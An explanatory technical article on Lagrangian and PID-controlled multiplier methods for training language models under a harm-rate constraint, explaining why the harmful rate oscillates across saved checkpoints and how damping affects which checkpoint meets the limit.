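# Oscillating safety constraints during training and the choice of a checkpoint to release

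## Training under a constraint, and what a checkpoint is

Developers often want a model that does its task well and also keeps some measure of harm below a limit. A company might train a language model to give helpful answers while requiring that at most 3% of its answers to a set of test prompts be harmful. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the software saves a copy of the model every 300 steps. Suppose the harmful rate is 4.4% for the copy from step 900, 2.7% at step 1,200, 2.1% at step 1,500, 3.6% at step 1,800 and 2.8% at step 2,100. Three of these five copies meet the limit, but if the company had planned to stop at step 1,800, its finished model would have exceeded it.

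The 3% rule is a constraint, which requires a measured cost to stay at or below a set limit. The violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds that limit. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the one from step 1,800 has a violation of 0.6 percentage points.

The figures above are invented, but the pattern is familiar from research on simulated robots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that models partway through this kind of training often violate their limits, even when theory says training will eventually produce a compliant one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and measured how often the cost exceeded the limit after first coming down to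 it. With the standard method, the cost was over the limit for between 20.8% and 47.3% of that stretch of training, depending on the task. A copy saved at a random point in that stretch would have had roughly the same chance of being over the limit.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in the 1990s. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit on the accumulated cost. A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action.

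A language model fits this scheme. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The process ends when the model produces its end marker or reaches the length limit. The weights determine the probability of each token, so changing the weights changes the policy.

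Two quantities describe how good and how harmful a policy is:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R_t ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · C_t ]

Here R_t and C_t are the reward and the cost at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

In the example, J is the average helpfulness score, J_C is the share of harmful answers and d is 0.03. A policy that satisfies the condition is called feasible, and only feasible policies are considered. A model with a harmful rate of 3.1% is ruled out, however helpful it is. A model at 1% gets no credit over one at 2.9%, as it would if reducing harm were a second goal rather than a constraint.

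As written, the condition applies only to the policy that training is meant to find. Stooke and colleagues also give a stricter version, which every policy produced during training must satisfy. The stricter version matters for a robot, which can break things while it learns. A language model usually has no public users during training, so the limit matters mainly for the copy that the developer releases.

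### The multiplier as a price on violation

Most training methods push a single number upwards and have no direct way of handling a side condition. The Lagrangian, which takes its name from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, folds the condition into the number:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is called the Lagrange multiplier, or simply the multiplier. Virginia Tech's *Lagrange dual problem*, a set of notes based on a standard textbook, explains it as a price. A firm may exceed a limit if it pays λ for each unit of excess, and it earns λ for each unit of its unused allowance. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and λ is 20. A model with a harmful rate of 5% is 0.02 over the limit and receives a penalty of 0.4 points of helpfulness, while a model at 1% is 0.02 under it and receives a bonus of 0.4 points. Training then favours any change that adds more than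 0.2 points of helpfulness for each extra percentage point of harm.

A penalty weighted by λ can reproduce a hard limit if an opponent sees the policy and then sets λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy violates the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than make the penalty term zero, which leaves J. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy. Real training only approximates this contest, by making small updates to the policy and to λ.

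Nobody knows the right price in advance. With λ too low the model violates the limit, and with λ too high it becomes so cautious that its reward suffers. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 fixed values on each of their four tasks and found that the best value differed from task to task, with reward dropping off above it. They could find no general intuition for choosing it. The common practice is to let the price move during training. After a round of updates to the policy, the software measures the cost and applies this rule, given here in the notation of the example but otherwise as in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning:

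λ_new = max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ reacts to the measured harmful rate. With η at 100 and λ at 20, a measured rate of 5% raises λ to 22. If the next measurement is 2%, λ falls to 21. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from turning negative, which would make training reward harm. λ stops changing only when the harmful rate equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the rate is at or below the limit. Until then, λ lags behind violations that have already happened, and this lag starts the swings in the harmful rate.

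A primal-dual method updates the model and the multiplier, in turn or together (the model's weights are the "primal" variables and the multiplier the "dual" one). A penalty method also subtracts a penalty, but the developer fixes the penalty's weight beforehand or raises it on a schedule. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a fixed weight is the rule above with η set to zero, and they argue against it wherever the requirement is not negotiable. They object that a weight sets the trade-off between task and harm rather than the level of harm, so a developer who wants 3% has to guess a weight, train a whole model, measure it and guess again. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed within a percentage point of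 the target, whereas 15 of the same 20 values did when used as η. The adaptive method reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, and they exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize the violation itself. They also concede that primal-dual training can oscillate or even diverge, so their argument is for stating the limit openly and then dealing with the instability.

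### A limit on the average and a limit on every answer

J_C is an average, so it can meet the limit even when some answers are unsafe. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where a scoring model assigns each answer a cost and anything above zero is unsafe. One answer scores −10 and the other scores 5, so the average is −2.5, which is under a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they began with a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit made it no safer.

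The 3% rule is slightly more reliable because each answer counts as either 0 or 1, so an extremely safe answer can't offset a harmful one. But it still allows 30 harmful answers in every 1,000. Those 30 may all concern one subject, and the score is the same whether they are rude remarks or recipes for poison.

The alternative is to limit every answer, requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for each prompt x and each answer y that the model might give. This is what people usually mean when they call a model safe. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) stated this as their goal in *Safe RLHF*, an early method for training language models under a harm constraint. They then replaced it with a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Training aims for this weaker limit, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence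 Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

There is some middle ground. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the fraction of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the model worse by more than a chosen threshold. Their argument against averages takes two lines. Let the damage be 1.5 on 5% of examples and zero on the rest. The average damage is 0.075, so an average limit of 0.1 is satisfied, although one example in twenty is far past a threshold of 1. (The numbers are only an illustration; their proof works for any threshold, provided that the threshold times the fraction stays below the average limit.)

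Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, also object to limiting the fraction of examples that violate a constraint, since those violations can then be arbitrarily bad. They give each training example its own limit and its own multiplier, which is larger for hard examples than for easy ones. On a safety task, the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with this method and 0.31 with a single multiplier. Tightening the average limit apparently does not have the same effect, since the large violations remained when they tried it on a passage-ranking task. Individual limits are a problem for examples that are outliers or conflict with the task, so the paper adds a way to loosen those limits at a penalty. A limit on each training example does not guarantee a limit on each future answer, though in their tests the improvement carried over to examples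 outside the training set.

Constrained reinforcement learning still usually sets limits on averages. Saying that a checkpoint "meets the limit" therefore normally means that its average is within the limit on the prompts chosen for testing.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint captures the exact value of every parameter in a model, according to *Training checkpoints*, a guide for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Loading a checkpoint with the code that defines the model restores the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved. Later training does not change the saved copy.

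Developers save many checkpoints for mundane reasons. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, the manual of a cloud service for training models, lists recovering from an unexpected interruption, resuming training later and studying the model at intermediate stages. None of these reasons depends on whether the model met a limit when the checkpoint was saved. OmniSafe groups the setting for how often to save the model with the logging options, separately from the settings for the cost limit and the multiplier. A run saves checkpoints on a schedule, regardless of the cost at that point.

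Developers sometimes publish a series of checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used every published checkpoint of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. There was one for every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360, plus the main release. More often, developers release a single checkpoint. They have good reason to, because each released version needs its own testing and upkeep, and customers expect the product to behave the same way from day to day.

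The released checkpoint need not be the last one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that the public version of a 120-billion-parameter model came from the periodic checkpoint at step 5,161, although training continued to step 5,184. The 23-step gap probably made little difference in that case, and nothing suggests that safety influenced the choice. But when the harmful rate swings above and below the limit during a run, the choice of checkpoint can determine whether the released model complies.

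Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of worrying less about violations during training and deploying the best model the run produced. On their training curves, they mark the point with the highest reward whose cost was under the limit. In the invented run at the start, a developer following that rule might choose step 2,100, with a harmful rate of 2.8%, over step 1,500, at 2.1%, if the later checkpoint were slightly more helpful. But the 2.8% is an estimate from a finite set of prompts, and a second set might give 3.2%.

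It is also uncertain whether the good behaviour will last after release. In that run, the copies from steps 1,200 and 1,500 comply with the constraint, while those from steps 900 and 1,800 do not. The developer can freeze the weights from step 1,500 so that later swings in the run won't affect them. But people will use the model with prompts unlike those in the test, and perhaps train it further. Compliance may or may not survive this, given that 300 more steps of the original training were enough to undo it.

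## Why training overshoots the limit and then over-corrects

Suppose that for the company with the 3% limit, the balancing value of λ is 20. At that value, the penalty for a small rise in the harmful rate exactly cancels the resulting gain in helpfulness. Training usually starts with λ at zero, so at first it rewards only helpfulness. Some changes that make answers more helpful also make them more harmful (a model that answers every question will answer the dangerous ones), so the harmful rate climbs past 3%.

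λ begins to grow only once the harmful rate exceeds the limit, and the penalty is too weak to stop the rate from climbing until λ reaches 20. The rate then peaks, say at 5%. This is still far above the limit, so λ keeps rising and the rate starts to fall. By the time the rate is back at 3%, λ may have reached 30.

The model now meets the limit, but the penalty weight λ is 30 when it should be 20. Training therefore keeps pushing the harmful rate down, and the model starts refusing harmless questions. With the step size η at 100, a harmful rate of 2% lowers λ by 1 per update, so λ needs ten such updates to get back to 20, and the harmful rate falls the whole time. Because the rate is still under the limit at that point, λ then drops below 20 and the rate starts to rise again.

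Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) describe this cycle in general terms in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. A long violation leaves the multiplier large, and if the multiplier doesn't shrink fast enough once the model complies, training enforces the constraint more strictly than the developer specified. The start of a run is especially difficult. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that policies usually begin far from safe, and that trying to close such a large gap at once leads to abrupt multiplier updates, overshoot and repeated violations.

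### Why the cost and the multiplier peak at different times

The multiplier grows fastest when the harmful rate is furthest above the limit, and stops growing when the rate falls back to the limit. It therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the rate does. Similarly, the water in a bath is deepest when the flow from the tap has dropped to match the flow down the drain, some time after the tap was running hardest.

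Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as a form of integral control, the engineering term for a rule that responds to accumulated error. In one of their runs, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase. They describe this phase difference as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

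When the cost crosses the limit, the multiplier is furthest from its balancing value, so the push on the cost is strongest. A checkpoint right at the limit therefore comes from the part of training when the cost was changing fastest, and the checkpoints just before and after it may be quite different.

If the software set λ to the best value for the current model instead of accumulating it slowly, the penalty would change abruptly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the policy stays fixed, the best response of the opponent who sets λ is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. With a maximum of 40, for example, λ would jump between zero and twice its balancing value each time the harmful rate crossed 3%. This happens even if the software knows the cost exactly. Slow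 accumulation makes the changes gradual, but it also delays them.

### The equation of a mass on a spring

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out when these swings die away. They treated training as continuous motion and the constraint as an equality. Let x be the model's weights, f(x) the quantity to minimise (here, the reward with its sign reversed) and g(x) the cost minus the limit. Training then follows two equations, in which a prime means a rate of change and ∇ means a slope with respect to the weights:

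x′ = −∇f − λ∇g  and  λ′ = αg

The first moves the weights downhill on the penalised objective. The second is the multiplier rule, with α as the multiplier's speed. Differentiating the first equation and putting the second into it gives a single equation, shown here as Stooke and colleagues write it:

x″ + A·x′ + α·g·∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the weights back towards the limit and grows with their distance from it. The middle term is the friction, and Platt and Barr call A the damping matrix. Its entries are curvatures, which measure how quickly the slopes of f and g change as the weights move.

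They proved convergence by tracking the system's energy. As in physics, this is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring, and its rate of change is −x′·A·x′. If A is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction, the energy keeps falling. If the weights and the multiplier also stay within bounds, the system comes to rest at a point that satisfies the constraint.

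The damping depends on curvature, which here means diminishing returns. When each extra point of harm adds less helpfulness than the last, the gain from overshooting shrinks as the overshoot grows, and this slows the rise in cost before the multiplier has caught up. Damping is weak when reward and cost both change almost linearly, because each extra point of harm then adds about as much helpfulness as the last, and little slows the rise in cost. Negative curvature amplifies the swings.

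Platt and Barr got oscillations that did not die down when they used the method to decode noisy signals, a problem with a linear objective. Adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation provided the missing damping. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough for grids of 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 values, and anything from 0.02 to 2 worked.

The speed α sets the stiffness of the spring. A stiffer spring swings faster and, for the same initial push, less far. This fits what Stooke and colleagues saw when they raised the multiplier's step size on a simulated robot. The swings in cost became shorter and smaller, and eventually disappeared. With a very large step size, however, the multiplier jumped between its extremes and the robot earned less reward on its task.

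### An example with no damping

The simplest undamped case has one weight, x, which is both the reward and the cost. The limit is d, and the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − d). Write u for the excess, x − d, which is negative when the cost is under the limit, and v for λ − 1, the distance from the balancing price (which is 1 here, since a unit of cost buys a unit of reward). The Lagrangian then simplifies to d − uv. With both step sizes at 0.1, each step does this:

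u_new = u − 0.1·v  and  v_new = v + 0.1·u

Start half a unit over the limit with the multiplier already at the right price, so that u = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| Step | Excess over the limit, u | Multiplier, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.01 | 1.54 |
| 32 | −0.59 | 0.97 |
| 47 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
| 63 | +0.68 | 1.00 |
| 126 | +0.94 | 0.99 |

The cost and the multiplier are a quarter cycle apart. The cost is almost exactly at the limit at steps 16 and 47, but the multiplier is far too high at step 16 and far too low at step 47. After 63 steps both have completed one cycle, and the cost exceeds the limit by 1.37 times as much as it did at the start.

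The growth comes from taking steps of finite length. With infinitely small steps, the pair (u, v) would follow a circle, but each finite step moves along a tangent and lands slightly outside it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general argument for bilinear problems, in which the objective is a product of the two sides' variables, as uv is here. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, where α is the step size, σ is the strength of the coupling between the two sides and i is the square root of −1. The imaginary part of an eigenvalue rotates the state, and its magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), determines whether the state grows or shrinks. The magnitude is above 1 for any step size, so the last model never settles, and only the average over the run converges.

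In the example, σ is 1 and the size is 1.005, which compounds to 1.37 over a full turn. Steps a tenth as long would cut the growth to 1.03 per turn, but each turn would take about 628 steps. Another remedy is to update λ first, then use the new λ to update the model. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a proof that alternating the updates this way keeps the state bounded in bilinear problems. In the example, the swings then neither grow nor shrink, so the cost keeps crossing the limit.

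With simultaneous updates, the growth also ends, because λ can't go below zero. λ reaches zero at step 169, during the third turn. The cost then rises by 0.1 a step until it passes the limit, where the next swing starts. From then on, the cost cycles between about 1.1 above the limit and about 1.3 below it.

If a developer saved a checkpoint at every step, about half of the checkpoints would violate the limit. In the first two turns, 63 of the 127 do, yet the average excess over those turns is less than 0.001. Because λ adds up the excesses, the average excess over any stretch equals the change in λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. (If λ hits zero on the way, the average is lower.) After two full turns λ has barely changed, so the average must be close to zero, however wide the swings were. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026)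 proves a version of this for a system that trains several agents at once. If the multiplier grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of updates, the long-run average cost meets the limit. According to the paper, this does not bound the number of episodes that violate the limit.

If the reward has diminishing returns, so that it becomes x − (a/2)·u², then a acts as a damping term. With step sizes of 0.1, the swings in cost shrink instead of growing when a is above 0.1, and the cost settles without swinging when a is 2 or more. Between those values, training crosses the limit several times before the cost settles, so a run that stops early may end with the cost above the limit.

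It is unclear whether language models have enough of this curvature. Li and colleagues point out that training usually penalises a model for drifting from its original version, which would make the objective strongly curved if training could adjust the probability of each answer directly. But training adjusts the weights, and the objective is not guaranteed to be strongly curved as a function of the weights.

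### What goes wrong with penalties

Fixing the penalty's weight to avoid the cycle would not steer the cost to the limit d in the example with no curvature. With a fixed weight c, the objective is x − c·(x − d), whose slope is 1 − c everywhere. The limit only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. The cost rises throughout training if c is 0.99 and falls throughout if c is 1.01. If c is exactly 1, every cost is equally good.

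Diminishing returns also help when the weight is fixed. With the curved reward, training settles at an excess of (1 − c)/a. If a is 2, an error of 0.1 in the weight changes the excess by 0.05. If a is 0.1, the same error changes it by 1. A small a therefore makes the problem hard for both approaches, because the adaptive multiplier swings and the fixed weight has to be almost exactly right.

When the curvature has the wrong sign, no fixed weight on the constraint gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which the task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. Any weight below 1 makes x = π/2 the best choice, which exceeds the limit, while any weight above 1 makes it x = 0, where sin(x) is zero but the task score is the worst possible. At exactly 1 the two ends tie. The right answer lies between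 them, and even the theoretically correct multiplier doesn't reach it when used as a fixed weight. An adaptive multiplier did reach it in their tests, but only with extra damping in its update rule.

In their other example, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero. A search for the right penalty weight, which halved the range of candidates each time, took seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of that target. Seven runs are practical for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model.

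A quadratic penalty is more forgiving, because its pull grows with the violation. In the running example, it changes the objective to x − (c/2)·u² whenever u is above zero. The slope is then 1 − c·u, and training stops where this is zero, at u = 1/c. The model therefore ends up over the limit by 0.1 for a weight of 10 and by 0.01 for a weight of 100. In general, the leftover violation is about the correct multiplier divided by c, which follows from a result in the lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming*. The penalty has no pull unless the limit is violated. Platt and Barr compare it to a rubber band, which has to stretch before it pulls, and warn that a machine built out of rubber bands would not hold together perfectly.

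In theory, raising c indefinitely leads to the exact solution, but in practice the step size limits how large c can be. Near the model's resting point, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc, where η is now the step size for the model, so the error shrinks only if ηc is below 2. With a step size of 0.1, c has to stay below 20, which leaves a violation of more than 0.05.

With c = 30, a model that starts exactly at the limit (u = 0) has no penalty, so the reward moves it to u = 0.1. The slope there is 1 − 3 = −2, and the next step takes the model to −0.1. The penalty is off below the limit, so the model returns to 0, and the sequence 0, 0.1, −0.1 repeats indefinitely. One checkpoint in three violates the limit. Most other starting points lead to less regular swings within the same band. This method has no multiplier or accumulated error, so the cycling comes purely from a correction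 that is too strong for the step length.

Smaller steps allow a larger c but make training slower. The MIT slides recommend raising c at a moderate rate because the problem becomes numerically harder to solve as c grows. Platt and Barr also note that a strong penalty satisfies the constraint quickly but tends to leave the system stuck in a poor solution.

### The same controller in early language-model training

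Language-model developers encountered this kind of feedback before most of them trained models under explicit harm limits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well with a second model, which has learned to predict human preferences. A model that strays too far from its original version can get high scores for incoherent text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration from OpenAI. The penalty was β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original.

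They first kept β constant. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β move:

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the model has drifted too far from the original and falls when the model is closer than the target. This is the multiplier rule, except that each update multiplies β instead of adding to it. Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller in log space, because each update changes the logarithm of β in proportion to the error. But the logarithm of β accumulates past errors much as λ does, so the rule can lag in the same way. The cap on e limits the change in β to 2% per update, so doubling β takes about 35 updates even when the model has drifted very far.

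*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the 2017 algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used for training, came with a cruder rule for adjusting β. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses this rule, which doubles β when the divergence reaches 1.5 times the target, halves it when the divergence falls to the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The divergence here measures how far the model moves in one round of updates, rather than its total drift from the original.

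*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports what looks like an over-correction in a language model. With the adaptive β, the reward under PPO rose at first, then began to drop midway through the run. The paper attributes the drop to the penalty, which grew until it dominated the reward because the model had moved so far from the original. Without any control, the reward ended higher, but the divergence was also much higher.

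Developers have since differed on whether to control the KL divergence. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses PID control to hold it near a target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that have dropped the KL penalty and still work well. A developer who drops the penalty but keeps a harm constraint also loses any damping the penalty provided.

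### Noise, delay and a slow multiplier

In the worked example the software gets the exact cost immediately, but in real training the cost has to be estimated and the estimate arrives late. Suppose the company estimates its harmful rate from 500 answers per update. If the true rate is 3%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.8 percentage points, and with η at 100 each such error moves λ by about 0.8. The errors partly cancel, but if the feedback did nothing to pull λ back, 100 updates would still typically shift it by about 8, which is large compared with its balancing value of 20. Noise of this kind can keep a weakly damped system swinging long after the original disturbance has died away. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of simulated tasks for testing safe training methods, reports results consistent with this. The constrained methods all kept their average cost within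 the limit on the speed-control tasks but oscillated strongly on the navigation tasks, which involve much more randomness.

The value of λ needed to balance the upward pressure on cost also changes during training. Stooke and colleagues explain that this pressure changes as the model gets better at its task, so even a correct initial guess for λ goes out of date.

Delay makes the swings grow much faster. If the multiplier in the worked example responds to the cost from five steps earlier, the swings grow by a factor of about 5.7 per turn instead of 1.37, and λ hits zero during the first turn. Such delays arise whenever the software collects data with one version of the model and updates another. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* describes a subtler problem with its training system, which receives episodes in the order they finish. That order can depend on their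 cost, so the measurements may be skewed as well as late. The paper also constructs a case in which the multiplier grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe. The part of the system that predicts cost cannot detect one unsafe action, so raising the multiplier gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

Replacing the single multiplier with a neural network that sets a separate one for each situation can worsen the oscillation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that such a network spreads each local overshoot to neighbouring situations, including safe ones. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that training curves were generally sensitive to the multiplier's step size, especially for a method with a multiplier network.

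Many developers also slow the multiplier down on purpose. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on updating it more slowly than the policy, and that a model may therefore go through many violating updates before the penalty takes full effect. If the worked example starts at the limit with λ at zero and both step sizes are 0.1, the first overshoot peaks at about 1.1 and lasts about 31 steps. Cutting the multiplier's step size to 0.001 raises the peak to about 10 and lengthens the overshoot to about 314 steps.

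A slow multiplier stabilises training, provided that the problem has some curvature. With equal step sizes, the swings disappeared once a reached 2, but a = 0.2 is enough when the multiplier is a hundred times slower. In that case, the cost climbs to 3.7 above the limit and then falls back towards it without ever crossing it, taking nearly 650 steps to come within 0.1. Although the curve looks smooth, every checkpoint after the first violates the limit.

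## Damping the cycle by changing how the multiplier is updated

The multiplier rule responds only to accumulated error, so when the harmful rate has come back down to 3%, λ still reflects the whole earlier violation. Stooke and colleagues tried the standard engineering remedy, PID control, which also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing.

### The PID rule, line by line

After each round of data collection, the software measures the cost J_C and makes four calculations. The small plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero.

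Δ = J_C − d

∂ = (J_C − J_C,prev)₊

I = (I + Δ)₊

λ = (K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)₊

Δ is the current excess over the limit, ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, and I is the running total of the excesses. The last line multiplies each by a constant called a gain and adds the results. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary multiplier rule with step size K_I.

Suppose the company with the 3% limit sets K_P to 1,000. The proportional term adds 20 to λ when the harmful rate is 5%, nothing when it is 3%, and −10 when it is 2%. If the rate is falling quickly, λ can therefore start to fall while the model is still over the limit. But the proportional term can't bring the model down to the limit alone. If the balancing value of λ is 20, a purely proportional rule keeps λ there only while the rate is 2 percentage points too high, the same kind of remaining violation that a quadratic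 penalty produces. The integral term removes this violation because it keeps growing until the excess is gone.

The derivative term can raise λ before any violation. If the harmful rate jumps from 1% to 2.5% between measurements, ∂ is positive although the rate is still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues set the term to zero when the cost falls. Otherwise a drop from 6% to 5% would subtract from λ and slow the recovery of a model that is still well over the limit.

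In the mass-on-a-spring equation, the proportional term changes the damping matrix from A to A + β·∇g∇gᵀ, where β is the term's strength. The added matrix is the constraint's slope multiplied by itself, so it is never negative, and it adds friction in the direction that changes the cost whether or not the reward has diminishing returns. A quadratic penalty adds the same matrix plus a second one that depends on the constraint's curvature and may offset the first. The derivative term acts more like extra mass, weakening both the friction and the spring, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability. They chose their gains by hand and left the theory of how to set them for later work.

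They also divide the training objective by 1 + λ. Without this, a λ of 20 makes the cost part of each update 20 times as large as it would be at a λ of 1, and steps that large can destabilise the model. After the division, the reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which sum to one. At a λ of 20 these are about 5% and 95%, so the model learns little about its task while λ is high.

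Because λ can now change quickly, the method uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, then combines their predictions. A single network trained on the combined score would have to relearn that score whenever λ changed. *Why Dedicated Critics*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that such a network is biased when the multipliers drift.

### The worked example with a proportional term

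In the undamped example, the excess u and the multiplier went round in growing circles. Now let λ be the sum of an integral part, which accumulates as before, and a proportional part K_P·u. If w is the distance of the integral part from its balancing value of 1, each step does this:

u_new = u − 0.1·(w + K_P·u)  and  w_new = w + 0.1·u

With K_P at 1, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of √0.91, or 0.954, so the deviation shrinks by about 4.6% per step. Start with u = 0.5 again and the integral part already right:

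| Step | Excess over the limit, u | Multiplier, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 1.50 |
| 12 | −0.01 | 1.28 |
| 24 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| 46 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 58 | +0.03 | 1.00 |
| 69 | +0.02 | 1.02 |

A full cycle now takes about 69 steps and reduces the deviation to 4% of its original size. When the cost first crosses the limit, λ is 1.28, compared with 1.54 in the undamped run, so the over-correction is much smaller.

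K_P has exactly the same effect as the curvature a in the previous section. The swings shrink when K_P is above 0.1, and at 2 or more the cost settles without swinging. But above about 20, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as happens with a quadratic penalty that is too strong for the step length.

The damping still works with some delay in the cost measurements. When they arrive five steps late, the swings grow 5.7-fold per cycle under the plain rule but shrink by more than half per cycle with K_P at 1. With a delay of seven steps, the swings grow even with K_P at 1.

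Of the first 70 checkpoints in the damped run, 35 are still over the limit, about the same share as without damping. The violations are smaller, though. After step 11, none exceeds 0.035, and the sum of all violations in the first turn falls from about 11.7 to 3.5. Damping can therefore look excellent or useless depending on whether one measures how far the checkpoints exceed the limit or how many do.

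### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues measured the total constraint violation in a run by adding up the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit at each update. Updates at or below the limit counted as zero, so a period of excessive caution could not cancel a violation.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The simulator places the hazards at random, often on the way to the goal, so increasing reward tends to increase cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The underlying training algorithm was PPO, and the proportional and derivative terms were smoothed because the cost estimates were noisy.

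The experiments covered four tasks and a wide range of values for K_I, with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and results were averaged over four runs for each setting. The plain rule produced oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks. Adding the proportional term reduced the summed violation on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. It also made K_I easier to choose, since a much wider range of values gave acceptable results. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise in cost near the limit.

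A very fast multiplier also stops the oscillation, but it lowers reward. The division by 1 + λ helps explain why. With K_I at 0.1, λ jumped between its extremes, so the robot alternated between learning almost only its task and almost only the constraint. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn both at every update.

The right gains depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten makes the right λ and the right gains ten times as large. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's gradient (the direction and rate of its steepest increase) to the same length as the reward's. After this rescaling, multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten barely changed the learning curves.

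### νPI, and why momentum can make things worse

The νPI rule of Sohrabi and colleagues has no derivative term, and its proportional term uses a running average of the error, ξ, in place of the latest value:

ξ_t = ν·ξ_(t−1) + (1 − ν)·e_t

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + κ_i·e_t + κ_p·(ξ_t − ξ_(t−1))

Here e is the excess over the limit and ν, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of smoothing. With ν at zero, this is ordinary proportional-integral (PI) control. For the company, let κ_i be 100 and κ_p be 1,000, and suppose the harmful rate falls from 5% to 4%. The plain rule would raise λ by 1 because the model is still over the limit, while νPI would lower it by 9 because the excess has halved. If the rate had instead risen from 4% to 5%, the plain rule would have raised λ by 2 and νPI would have raised it by 12.

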